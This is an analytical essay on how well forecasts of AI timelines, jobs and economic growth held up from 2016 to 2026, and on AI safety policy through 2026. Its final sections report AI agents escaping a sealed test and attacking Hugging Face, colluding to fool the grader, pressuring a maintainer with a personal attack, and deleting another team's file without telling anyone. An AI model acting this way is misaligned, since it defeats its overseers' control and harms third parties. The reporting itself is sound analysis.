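On a fairly skeptical view of AI, the letter's forecast may turn out to be right. In a Forecasting Research Institute poll of its expert panel in April and May 2026, the median expert put the chance of general AI before 2100 at 80 percent and, if it does come, the chance of it coming by 2039 at 25 percent. Multiplying these gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, and somewhat less by 2036. American intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as a probability of 5 to 20 percent, so the forecast would still be just about accurate by that standard.

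This may be too generous, because the institute's definition is more demanding than the council's definition of general AI. Under the institute's definition, an AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Under the council's, it only has to match "a person," which should come sooner.

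The panel has also underestimated the pace of progress before. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best agent at the end of 2026 to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours, but Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is at the other extreme. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent. He defines this as a system that can do the cognitive things people typically can, which is closer to the council's definition than the panel's is. Legg has an interest in sounding optimistic, but he made a similar forecast in a blog post at the end of 2011, giving a distribution of dates centered on 2028. That post was available to the White House in 2016.

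If the true odds lie anywhere between Legg's estimate and the panel's, "very unlikely" is no longer a reasonable description of them. The council also had reason to be more cautious when it published the letter, because it cited in another footnote a review that found technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead "rarely better than coin-flips."

### Who did better, and why

The council's best source was the expert survey it cited, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The survey reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. It defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

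Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected to their sample. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on general AI, a subject that attracts people who believe in it. In his own, much larger survey, AI experts put the 50% chance at 2061 and roboticists put it at 2065. Walsh was right about the method, but the unrepresentative group's forecast now looks more accurate, because the median of the institute's 2026 panel is 2050 for a definition that is in some ways stricter.

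The 2016 survey by Grace and Salvatier's team gave a similar date to Walsh's. Their definition was harsher than Müller and Bostrom's, since machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. Later surveys asked much the same question:

| When researchers answered | Year with an even chance | Year with a 10 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2025 |
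| 2022 | 2060 | 2029 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2027 |

The forecasts hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the transformer, the scaling laws and GPT-3. They then moved 13 years earlier in a single round, after ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) even found that researchers who had answered in 2016 gave a later date when asked again in late 2019, 2076 instead of 2062, though the sample was small and the change was not statistically significant. A product that researchers could try for themselves apparently influenced their forecasts more than published results in their own field did.

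These dates also depend heavily on wording. When the 2016 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the year by which respondents saw an even chance moved from 2061 to 2138, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. An official would have been wise to ignore the exact year and look at the spread of forecasts. The researchers surveyed gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be better than people at everything within nine years, and most governments would plan for a flood or an epidemic with those odds. The survey came out too late for the council to cite, but Müller and Bostrom's respondents had also disagreed widely.

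Two published reactions to the council's report disagreed about its timeline. Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh, a leading researcher in automated mathematical reasoning, approved of it in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), writing that the council "wisely ignores" fears of superintelligence. He called narrow systems "idiot savants," described progress toward general AI as disappointing and saw "no sign that this will improve in the foreseeable future." He was ahead of the council in passing on a warning that AI might affect professional jobs as well as low-skilled ones.

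Bill Hibbard thought the White House report badly underestimated AI. The report mentioned that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Hibbard instead compared AI to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He expected the richest data companies to build machines that would converse as well as people do, become constant companions and teach children to talk. He worried about how such machines might manipulate their users.

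Machines that can hold a conversation reached the public six years later, and many people now use them as companions. Hibbard's near-term forecast was much closer to what happened than Bundy's, but he gave no dates, which made it hard to prove wrong. He also expected AI to leave many people unemployed "in the near term," and that hasn't happened.

More recent forecasts are easier to score because they include numbers and deadlines. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) collected predictions from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

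Todd, a writer on AI who compared predictions with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026, found the same order. Superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, AI experts were more accurate, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy."

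Officials still have reason to question what company leaders say. Progress was unusually fast in Todd's period, and Ford's executives, who were also insiders, made a promise about driverless cars that was a worse forecast than any the superforecasters made.

The better forecasters were mostly those who extended a measured trend, such as the growth of computing power, and accepted the result even when it sounded absurd. The worse ones looked at how far current systems were from human ability and assumed that such a large gap would take a long time to close. Todd admits to a version of this error. On many tests progress is exponential at first, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, but it looks like almost nothing. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end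 of 2026. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

Forecasting from a trend works only if it is the right trend. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Its original model relied on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in that approach, since nobody knows what task length would be enough, and added estimates based on programmers' productivity and company revenue. Similarly, self-driving companies' cars drove more and more miles between human interventions for years, but that trend did not indicate when a car would be safe enough to drive alone.

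## 2016 to 2026: forecasts of jobs and growth, compared with results

Technology companies took most of their economic forecasts from other organizations. Intel opened its 2019 strategy with a sum from the accounting and consulting firm PwC and began its pages on jobs with a percentage from the consultancy McKinsey. Its 2017 paper took market sizes from a bank and a market research firm. Intel left out the method and warnings that came with each number.

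### Where the $15.7 trillion came from

Intel wrote that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, "representing a potential 20% increase." The dollar figure comes from PwC's *Sizing the prize* (June 2017). PwC explained its method more fully in *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (February 2018).

PwC's economists first estimated how much AI raises the productivity of companies that use it, drawing on PwC's earlier work on how many jobs machines could take over. PwC staff and Fraunhofer, a German research organization, then scored nearly 300 uses of AI on how much they would improve products, for example by saving customers time. The economists put both sets of results into a model of the world economy to estimate how wages, prices, trade and new businesses would respond.

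Productivity accounted for $6.6 trillion of the total and extra consumer demand for $9.1 trillion, so more than half of the total depends on PwC's scores for product quality. PwC admitted that turning these scores into economic quantities was the most challenging part, because there was little research to draw on. It also ran three alternative cases. The lowest, in which the world takes ten years longer to adopt AI, gave $11.2 trillion. The three cases varied the pace of adoption and the value of better products, but not how much AI helps a firm that adopts it.

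Intel's 20 percent figure is too high. PwC put world output at about $75 trillion in 2016 and expected about $114 trillion in 2030 without the gain from AI. PwC's estimated $15.7 trillion gain is 14 percent of the 2030 figure and 21 percent of the 2016 one, so Intel probably divided by the wrong year's output. A 20 percent increase in 2030 would be almost $23 trillion. The difference of about $7 trillion is as large as PwC's whole estimate for China.

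The more serious omission is PwC's warning that its figure was the potential "size of the economic prize" and not a direct estimate of future growth. The baseline already assumed that technology would keep improving at its historical rate, and PwC found it very hard to say whether AI would add to that rate or only help to sustain it. The estimate is therefore nearly impossible to refute, because if world output reaches exactly $114 trillion in 2030, PwC can say that it would have been lower without AI.

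In 2016 a Facebook-funded study by the consultancy Analysis Group estimated that AI would add between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion in total over ten years, according to PwC. That is at most 0.4 percent of world output a year. A year later ITI, Facebook's trade association, instead quoted a much larger figure of $13 trillion by 2025.

### The growth it would take

The prize is easier to judge as a growth rate. Over the 14 years from 2016 to 2030, PwC's two paths work out as follows:

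without the gain: (114 ÷ 75)^(1/14) − 1 ≈ 3.0 percent a year

with the gain: (129.7 ÷ 75)^(1/14) − 1 ≈ 4.0 percent a year

AI therefore has to add about one percentage point to world growth every year for 14 years. The slow-adoption case needs about 0.7 points.

Actual growth was about 2.7 percent a year from 2016 to 2025, according to World Bank figures. The pandemic explains much of the shortfall, and PwC's forecast had excluded shocks of that kind. Without 2020 and 2021, growth was close to 3 percent a year, the rate PwC projected without the gain from AI.

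PwC expected the effect to start small and build up, so a slow start doesn't prove its forecast wrong. But if AI has added nothing by the end of 2026, it would have to add about 3.3 points a year to growth over the next four years to reach the full gain PwC forecast, or 2.4 points to reach the slow-adoption figure. For the full gain, the world economy would have to grow by more than 6 percent a year until 2030. It last grew that fast in 2021, when countries were reopening after the pandemic.

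AI has probably contributed something to productivity growth, at least in the United States. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose by about 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has risen by roughly 2 percent a year since, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI may account for some of that half-point increase, but much of it came before most firms used AI, and few other rich countries have seen a similar improvement.

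The rival forecasts look no better. Accenture, whose estimate Britain's 2017 review used, expected AI to raise American growth from 2.6 percent a year to 4.6 percent by 2035. Growth was between 2 and 3 percent each year from 2023 to 2025. ITI's $13 trillion would have been more than a tenth of world output in 2025, and the growth figures show no sign of an effect that large.

### McKinsey's 45 percent

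Intel's jobs figure, that "45 percent of work activities could potentially be automated," estimates what already demonstrated technology could do, though it is often mistaken for a forecast of job losses. McKinsey Quarterly's *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, from November 2015, describes the method. McKinsey's researchers divided American work into about 2,000 activities, rated what each one requires on 18 abilities, such as fine motor skills or sensing emotion, and judged whether the technology could meet those requirements. They found that it could for activities making up 45 percent of the total.

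The estimate has no date, and the researchers said they had no definitive view on how fast the change would come. They also did not expect whole jobs to disappear. They thought existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5 percent of occupations, but could automate at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations.

Two of McKinsey Quarterly's estimates have aged very well. It reported that 45 percent of work activities were already automatable, and that another 13 percent would become so if software could understand language as well as a typical person. Software can now do that in most office settings, and in June 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute raised its estimate to between 60 and 70 percent of employees' time, mainly because of language. The earlier and later figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the earlier total of 58 percent was a good guess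 at the later estimate.

The researchers also found that well-paid people were exposed to automation. They estimated that existing technology could take over more than 20 percent of a chief executive's working time, but very little of the work of a home health aide or a landscaper. Intel quoted the 45 percent figure and, a few sentences later, told the government to expect disruption particularly in "lower knowledge based positions." The research it quoted gave reasons to doubt that view, which was common in 2019.

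### Market sizes that depend on the definition

Intel's 2017 paper repeated a Bank of America Merrill Lynch forecast that the market for AI and robotics would reach $153 billion by 2020. The forecast consisted of $83 billion for robots and $70 billion for AI-based analytics, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Where Merrill Lynch Sees AI and Robot Stocks Going From Here* (2017). The robot figure included related software and sensors, which had tripled the bank's figure for 2014 from $10.7 billion to $32 billion, according to Fortune (2015).

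In August 2020 the research firm IDC (2020) expected AI revenue that year to be $156.5 billion. This is weak support for the bank's forecast because IDC didn't count robots, and most of its total was ordinary business software with some AI in it, such as programs for managing customers. Two years later, after adding new kinds of software to its count, IDC (2022) reported revenue of $383.3 billion for 2021, up 20.7 percent. That implies about $318 billion for 2020, roughly double its earlier figure.

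| Estimate of the market in 2020 | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, 2015 forecast | Robots with software and sensors, and AI-based analytics | $153 billion |
| IDC forecast, as PwC quoted it in 2018 | AI revenue | Almost $50 billion |
| IDC, August 2020 | AI software, hardware and services, including products that work without their AI | $156.5 billion |
| IDC, implied by its 2022 figures | The same, with more kinds of software | About $318 billion |
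| IDC, implied by its 2022 figures | Only software that depends on AI, plus hardware and services | About $67 billion |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the bank's $70 billion forecast for analytics, and it is close. The bank's $83 billion forecast for robots was further off. The International Federation of Robotics counted $6.7 billion in sales of professional service robots, such as surgical machines, and $4.4 billion in sales of consumer robots in 2020. Industrial robots brought in roughly $13 billion more. Even if software and installation tripled the industrial figure, the total would be about $50 billion, well short of the forecast.

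Merrill Lynch also expected robots to perform 45 percent of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10 percent. (This is unrelated to McKinsey's 45 percent.) Nobody measures the share of tasks that robots perform, but the federation's count of robots per 10,000 factory workers a little more than doubled between 2016 and 2023, far less than the 4.5-fold increase Merrill Lynch expected in robots' share of tasks.

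Intel's other forecast was that AI in health care would grow from $633 million in 2014 to $6 billion in 2021. It came from Frost & Sullivan (2016), whose exact figure was $6.66 billion. Later estimates for 2021 are $6.1 billion, which Intel's *AI in Healthcare* quotes from one research vendor, and $6.71 billion, from another vendor's *AI in Healthcare Market*.

This is less impressive than it looks, because these vendors also have to decide what counts as AI and estimate the sales of private companies. Frost & Sullivan seems to have revised its own estimates. Healthcare Innovation's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare to reach $6.16 by 2022* reports that a later study by the firm forecast a market of $6.16 billion in 2022, after growth of 68.55 percent a year from 2018. That implies a market of less than $0.8 billion in 2018, compared with the $2.4 billion implied by the original forecast.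 The later study covered health care software, so its scope may have been narrower. It also found that only 15 to 20 percent of users were actively using AI to change how they delivered care.

### Who the White House expected to lose work

A month before President Obama left office, his economic and science advisers published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (Executive Office of the President, 2016), the follow-up on jobs promised in the October report.

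The advisers started with a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. Frey and Osborne had asked machine-learning experts to judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, and used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. They concluded that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk over the next decade or two. Researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole jobs, and that most jobs mix tasks that are easy to automate with tasks that are hard to automate. They estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at risk. The Executive Office of the President published both estimates without choosing between them.

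It was much more definite about who would be affected. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, sorted Frey and Osborne's occupations by pay and reported that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent of those paying more. (The accompanying chart labels the same numbers as the median probability of automation in each group, which is a different measure.) The OECD researchers found a similar pattern. They estimated that 44 percent of workers who hadn't finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

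The council's own calculation covered six groups of drivers, about 3.7 million jobs in all, and estimated how much of each job would remain without the driving. It counted only 30 to 40 percent of school bus driver jobs as threatened, because those drivers also look after children, compared with 80 to 100 percent of long-distance trucking jobs. The total was 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs lost or substantially altered.

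The council warned that this might take decades, and very little of it has happened so far. The Labor Department counted about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers in 2015 and more than 2 million in 2023.

The advisers thought people would keep their advantage in creativity, judgment and social skills, which are used mostly in well-paid work. On this assumption, Frey and Osborne gave maids a 69 percent chance of automation, and writers and software application developers about 4 percent each. The Executive Office of the President briefly discussed the possibility that AI would take over routine mental work, and noted that it was improving at translation and basic writing. But it called this more extreme scenario speculative and based its numbers on the view that people would keep their advantage.

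### Whom general-purpose models affected first

Newer studies have found nearly the opposite pattern, because chatbots could write and program before robots could clean. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, counted a task as exposed if a language model could help a person finish it in half the time without loss of quality. The paper estimated that about 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that 19 percent had at least half exposed. Exposure generally rose with pay.

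A job exposed to AI is not necessarily at risk, because a lawyer who drafts twice as fast may take on more clients. Payroll records are better evidence of how employment is changing. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied millions of workers paid through ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

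AI may not be the cause, since technology firms had hired too many people in 2021 and interest rates then rose. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm, and the pattern remained when they left out technology companies. A firm could still have cut back on junior programmers for some other reason.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found almost no effect on pay or hours up to 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. In March 2026 the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among Americans in the most exposed jobs, but some sign that firms were hiring fewer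 young people into those jobs.

These results are compatible because a firm that needs fewer junior staff can stop recruiting without changing anyone else's pay or hours. Most workers would then see no change, while new graduates would struggle to find a first job.

### The economy in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, lower than when the White House advisers wrote. But hiring had stalled, and employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs" (December 2026).

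Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss each month. The count could be too high, because companies that hired too many people may blame AI to reassure investors. It could also be too low, because it leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire because of AI.

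Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend, more than all the layoffs it had counted. Few people who lost office jobs will have taken these, and many of the jobs will end when the buildings are finished. They are still the largest identifiable group of new jobs from AI, and the forecasters did not predict them. The Executive Office of the President had suggested that jobs would grow for data managers, AI mechanics, city planners and philosophers. PwC expected the equivalent of air traffic controllers for driverless cars.

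A quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60 percent of those in computing and publishing, according to the Census Bureau figures in the same Fortune article. In McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, no more than the year before.

Students have reacted faster than employers. Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in the fall of 2026 and by 18 percent over two years, according to Business Standard's "Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs" (October 2026). Nearly every company and government in these years had wanted more people to study the subject. Students may be overreacting, as they did after the dot-com crash, when enrollment also fell sharply before recovering.

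### Early, or unfit for planning

It is reasonable to argue that the growth forecasts were right but early. Factories took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around electric motors. Most firms have had useful language models for less than four years, and only a quarter of firms use AI at all. PwC's "delayed revolution" case, in which adoption starts late and then speeds up, still projected a gain of $14.2 trillion by 2030. A gain of that size will probably not arrive by then, but it is plausible in the 2030s, especially if AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

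This defense doesn't work for jobs, because the main error was about who would be affected. A government that believed the 2016 analysis would have retrained truck drivers, whom employers were still hiring, and would have seen little reason to worry about a 23-year-old programmer. The White House table may look better if robots eventually take over lower-paid manual work. But officials plan for one decade at a time, and for this decade the table had the order of risk nearly backwards.

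The ranges were also too wide to plan around. A labor ministry can't budget for an effect on anywhere from 9 to 47 percent of jobs, and an output figure that PwC itself wouldn't call a growth forecast is no guide to future tax revenue. These numbers were good for persuading officials that AI mattered, which was true, but gave them very little basis for deciding what to do about it.

The clearest losers in the payroll records so far are young people looking for their first job. The help that Intel and the White House proposed was designed for people who had already had one. Intel wanted benefits for people whose jobs AI had replaced, and the Executive Office of the President suggested wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs.

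## 2023 to 2026: safety enters government policy and company recommendations

None of the company papers from 2017 to 2020 asked for a new AI regulator, but Google proposed one in June 2026. In between, ChatGPT brought a general-purpose model to the public, and governments wrote rules for such models, withdrew some of those rules and began writing others.

### What changed in 2023

Early in 2023, ordinary users began to see misaligned behavior. In February, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, threatened some early users and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft had not intended this, and the older strategy papers had described a different kind of failure, in which a machine with one job does it badly.

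In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two weeks later, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts, share information about risks and guard unreleased models against theft. Like ITI's 2017 principles, these promises carried no penalty for breaking them, but they were much easier to check because it is clear whether a company has let outsiders test its model.

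President Biden made part of this compulsory on October 30, 2023. Using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, he ordered companies to report any training run that used more than 10^26 operations and to hand over the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months later.

Two days after Biden's order, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the declaration's warning about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent." The European experts had cut a similar description of misalignment from their guidelines four years before the summit.

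Before the summit, British ministers asked the leading companies how they handled safety. Google DeepMind wrote in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that future models might take harmful actions because of "failures of alignment" even if nobody intended it, a subject it had left out of its 2016 letter to the White House. It also said it was building tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself without permission, although it thought current models were unlikely to need them. That argument for early preparation does not appear in the industry papers of 2019.

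Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute to test models, and both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The British institute still studies misbehaving models.

### The European rules for general-purpose models

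EU lawmakers were already negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. Developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Act presumes it poses "systemic risk," and the developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

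The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists four risks that every developer of a model with systemic risk has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused.

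These duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The delay the Commission proposed in November 2025 concerned high-risk systems and did not change these dates.

Many governments outside Europe still write strategies much like those of 2019. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and statements. Every strategy presents AI as a means of economic development. Discussion of safety in them is mostly about disinformation, privacy, bias and similar present harms. Iluobe and Selvan accept that poor countries have more urgent problems but point out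 that disinformation and surveillance are urgent too.

### The American turn of 2025 and 2026

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the same audience that the biggest risk could be missing out. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* contrasts this mood with calls from Google's own researchers for more preparation.

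The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is mostly about data centers, exports and removing rules. It also recommends research on controlling AI and on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), as well as government tests of frontier models for national security risks. This goes further than the 2019 research plan, where all three new security programs dealt with attacks on AI. The Action Plan has no budget of its own.

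States went further. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in September 2025. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. New York passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

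The Trump administration objected to this patchwork. In December 2025, the president signed an order on federal pre-emption of state AI laws, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so these laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

By then models had become very good at finding security flaws in software, and the administration's position shifted. In May 2026 the administration prepared an order on advanced AI, but abruptly postponed it after inviting company executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2.

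*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order published in the Federal Register, gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using a classified test of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The president specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

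Biden's order required companies to share the results of their own tests, while Trump's June order lets agencies examine the model itself, but only if the company agrees. The bigger gap is that the June order covers models based on their hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that cheated on half its tasks but was poor at hacking.

### Google in 2019 and in 2026

Google set out its current position the same month in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). In 2019 it had thought existing law and self-regulation would be enough in nearly every case.

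| Point | Google in January 2019 | Google in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Existing regulators, and companies themselves | A new private body, paid for by industry and supervised by a federal agency with a final veto |
| Who checks | Mostly the company | Independent auditors, every year |
| What they check | Whether a product is safe | At first, whether the company followed its own safety framework; later, technical standards |
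| Before release | The developer decides | The developer attests that it followed its framework and tested properly |
| Who sees the result | Customers see a mark; regulators may ask for documents | The new body, in confidence |
| Dangers discussed | Accidents, wrong objectives, attacks | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Everyday AI | Existing law | Existing law, with new rules on children and on labeling AI images |

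Google calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organization. The closest model is FINRA, a private organization overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission that writes and enforces binding rules for American stockbrokers. Such a body could pay market salaries to attract people who understand frontier AI models, whom government agencies struggle to hire. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. A company would have to join once it developed a frontier model. Google would use 10^26 operations to define such models until experts wrote a definition based on what a model can do.

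This is a real change, because the company once wanted to award most of its own safety marks and now accepts outside auditors and a regulator with power over its launches. Dismissing the plan just because industry pays for it would also be unfair, since American brokers fund FINRA and FINRA still fines them.

But for some years the auditors would check each company against its own rules. They would work from predefined sets of documents, such as the summaries developers publish with each model. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the report was final, and the report would not be public. Such an audit can show whether a company follows its framework, but not whether the framework is any good. Google acknowledges this limit by calling the audits "procedural," which it explains by saying that substantive benchmarks don't exist yet.

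Google's 2026 paper does not mention misalignment or loss of control. Its definition of a dangerous model covers only help with cyberattacks and weapons, which is misuse. Google's 2019 paper gave the example of a cleaning robot, but the 2026 paper has no similar example, even though the problem the robot illustrated is now far more common.

Google knew about the risk of misalignment. Axios reported that in April 2025 DeepMind published a 145-page paper that named misalignment as one of four main kinds of risk and warned that general AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Shane Legg told Axios that safety had become "a bad word in a certain political sphere." This political climate may be why a paper for Washington focuses on hackers and weapons, which worry both Republicans and Democrats.

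The omission may do less harm than it seems to. A model that can help build a weapon is usually good at most other things, so a test for misuse would probably put the right companies under the new body's oversight. DeepMind's safety framework has covered misalignment since 2025, so an auditor checking Google against it would have to look at that section. But other companies could leave misalignment out of their frameworks, and a regulator that Congress set up to deal with cyberattacks and weapons would hire experts in those subjects.

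### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft asked for

OpenAI moved away from supporting regulation and then partly back. In its March 2025 comments on the Action Plan, it proposed that companies get relief from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Two months later Altman, who had suggested licenses in 2023, told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In an April 2026 paper on industrial policy, OpenAI proposed audits for a small number of the most capable models. It also called for government plans to contain dangerous systems that nobody could recall, including ones that copy themselves.

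Anthropic has been the most explicit of the four about misalignment. In March 2025 it asked the government to test models for national security risks and to tighten chip export controls. That July it proposed that the largest developers be legally required to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including harm from misaligned models acting on their own, and in September it endorsed the California bill. The commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* reports that by 2026 the company had paused its riskiest reinforcement learning (training in which a model repeats tasks for a score) and was calling for frontier development to be paced worldwide.

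David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would benefit it. The charge deserves some weight, since a leading company can gain from a rule that slows the whole industry. But it fits the 2025 proposal poorly, because that proposal exempted smaller firms and would have applied to Anthropic itself.

Microsoft has moved furthest from its 2023 position. That year it proposed licenses for highly capable models and "safety brakes" for AI that runs power grids or other infrastructure. When its president, Brad Smith, testified to the Senate in May 2025, he spoke mostly about electricity, skilled workers and exports. Microsoft could still help write the rules, because it is a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose guidelines Google wants its new regulator to draw on.

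The companies also differ in how much they let outsiders see. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk. Anthropic can still redact confidential information. This is much more access than Google's auditors would get from a fixed set of documents.

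### Reward hacking in commercial systems

The robot that switched off its own camera in the 2016 example was imaginary and harmed nobody outside the room, but in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that the agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the software that marked the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents were responsible.

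Anthropic (2026) describes another case outside a laboratory, in which the volunteer in charge of a free software library rejected a change proposed by an agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure him into changing his mind.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of test runs in which each of 20 models, working as agents, cheated on ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, Faisal reports, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

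| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top models are not reliable. Gray Swan repeated each test only five times, and the range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Neither the small number of repetitions nor Gray Swan's business with developers could explain a gap as large as the one between 1 percent and 60 percent.

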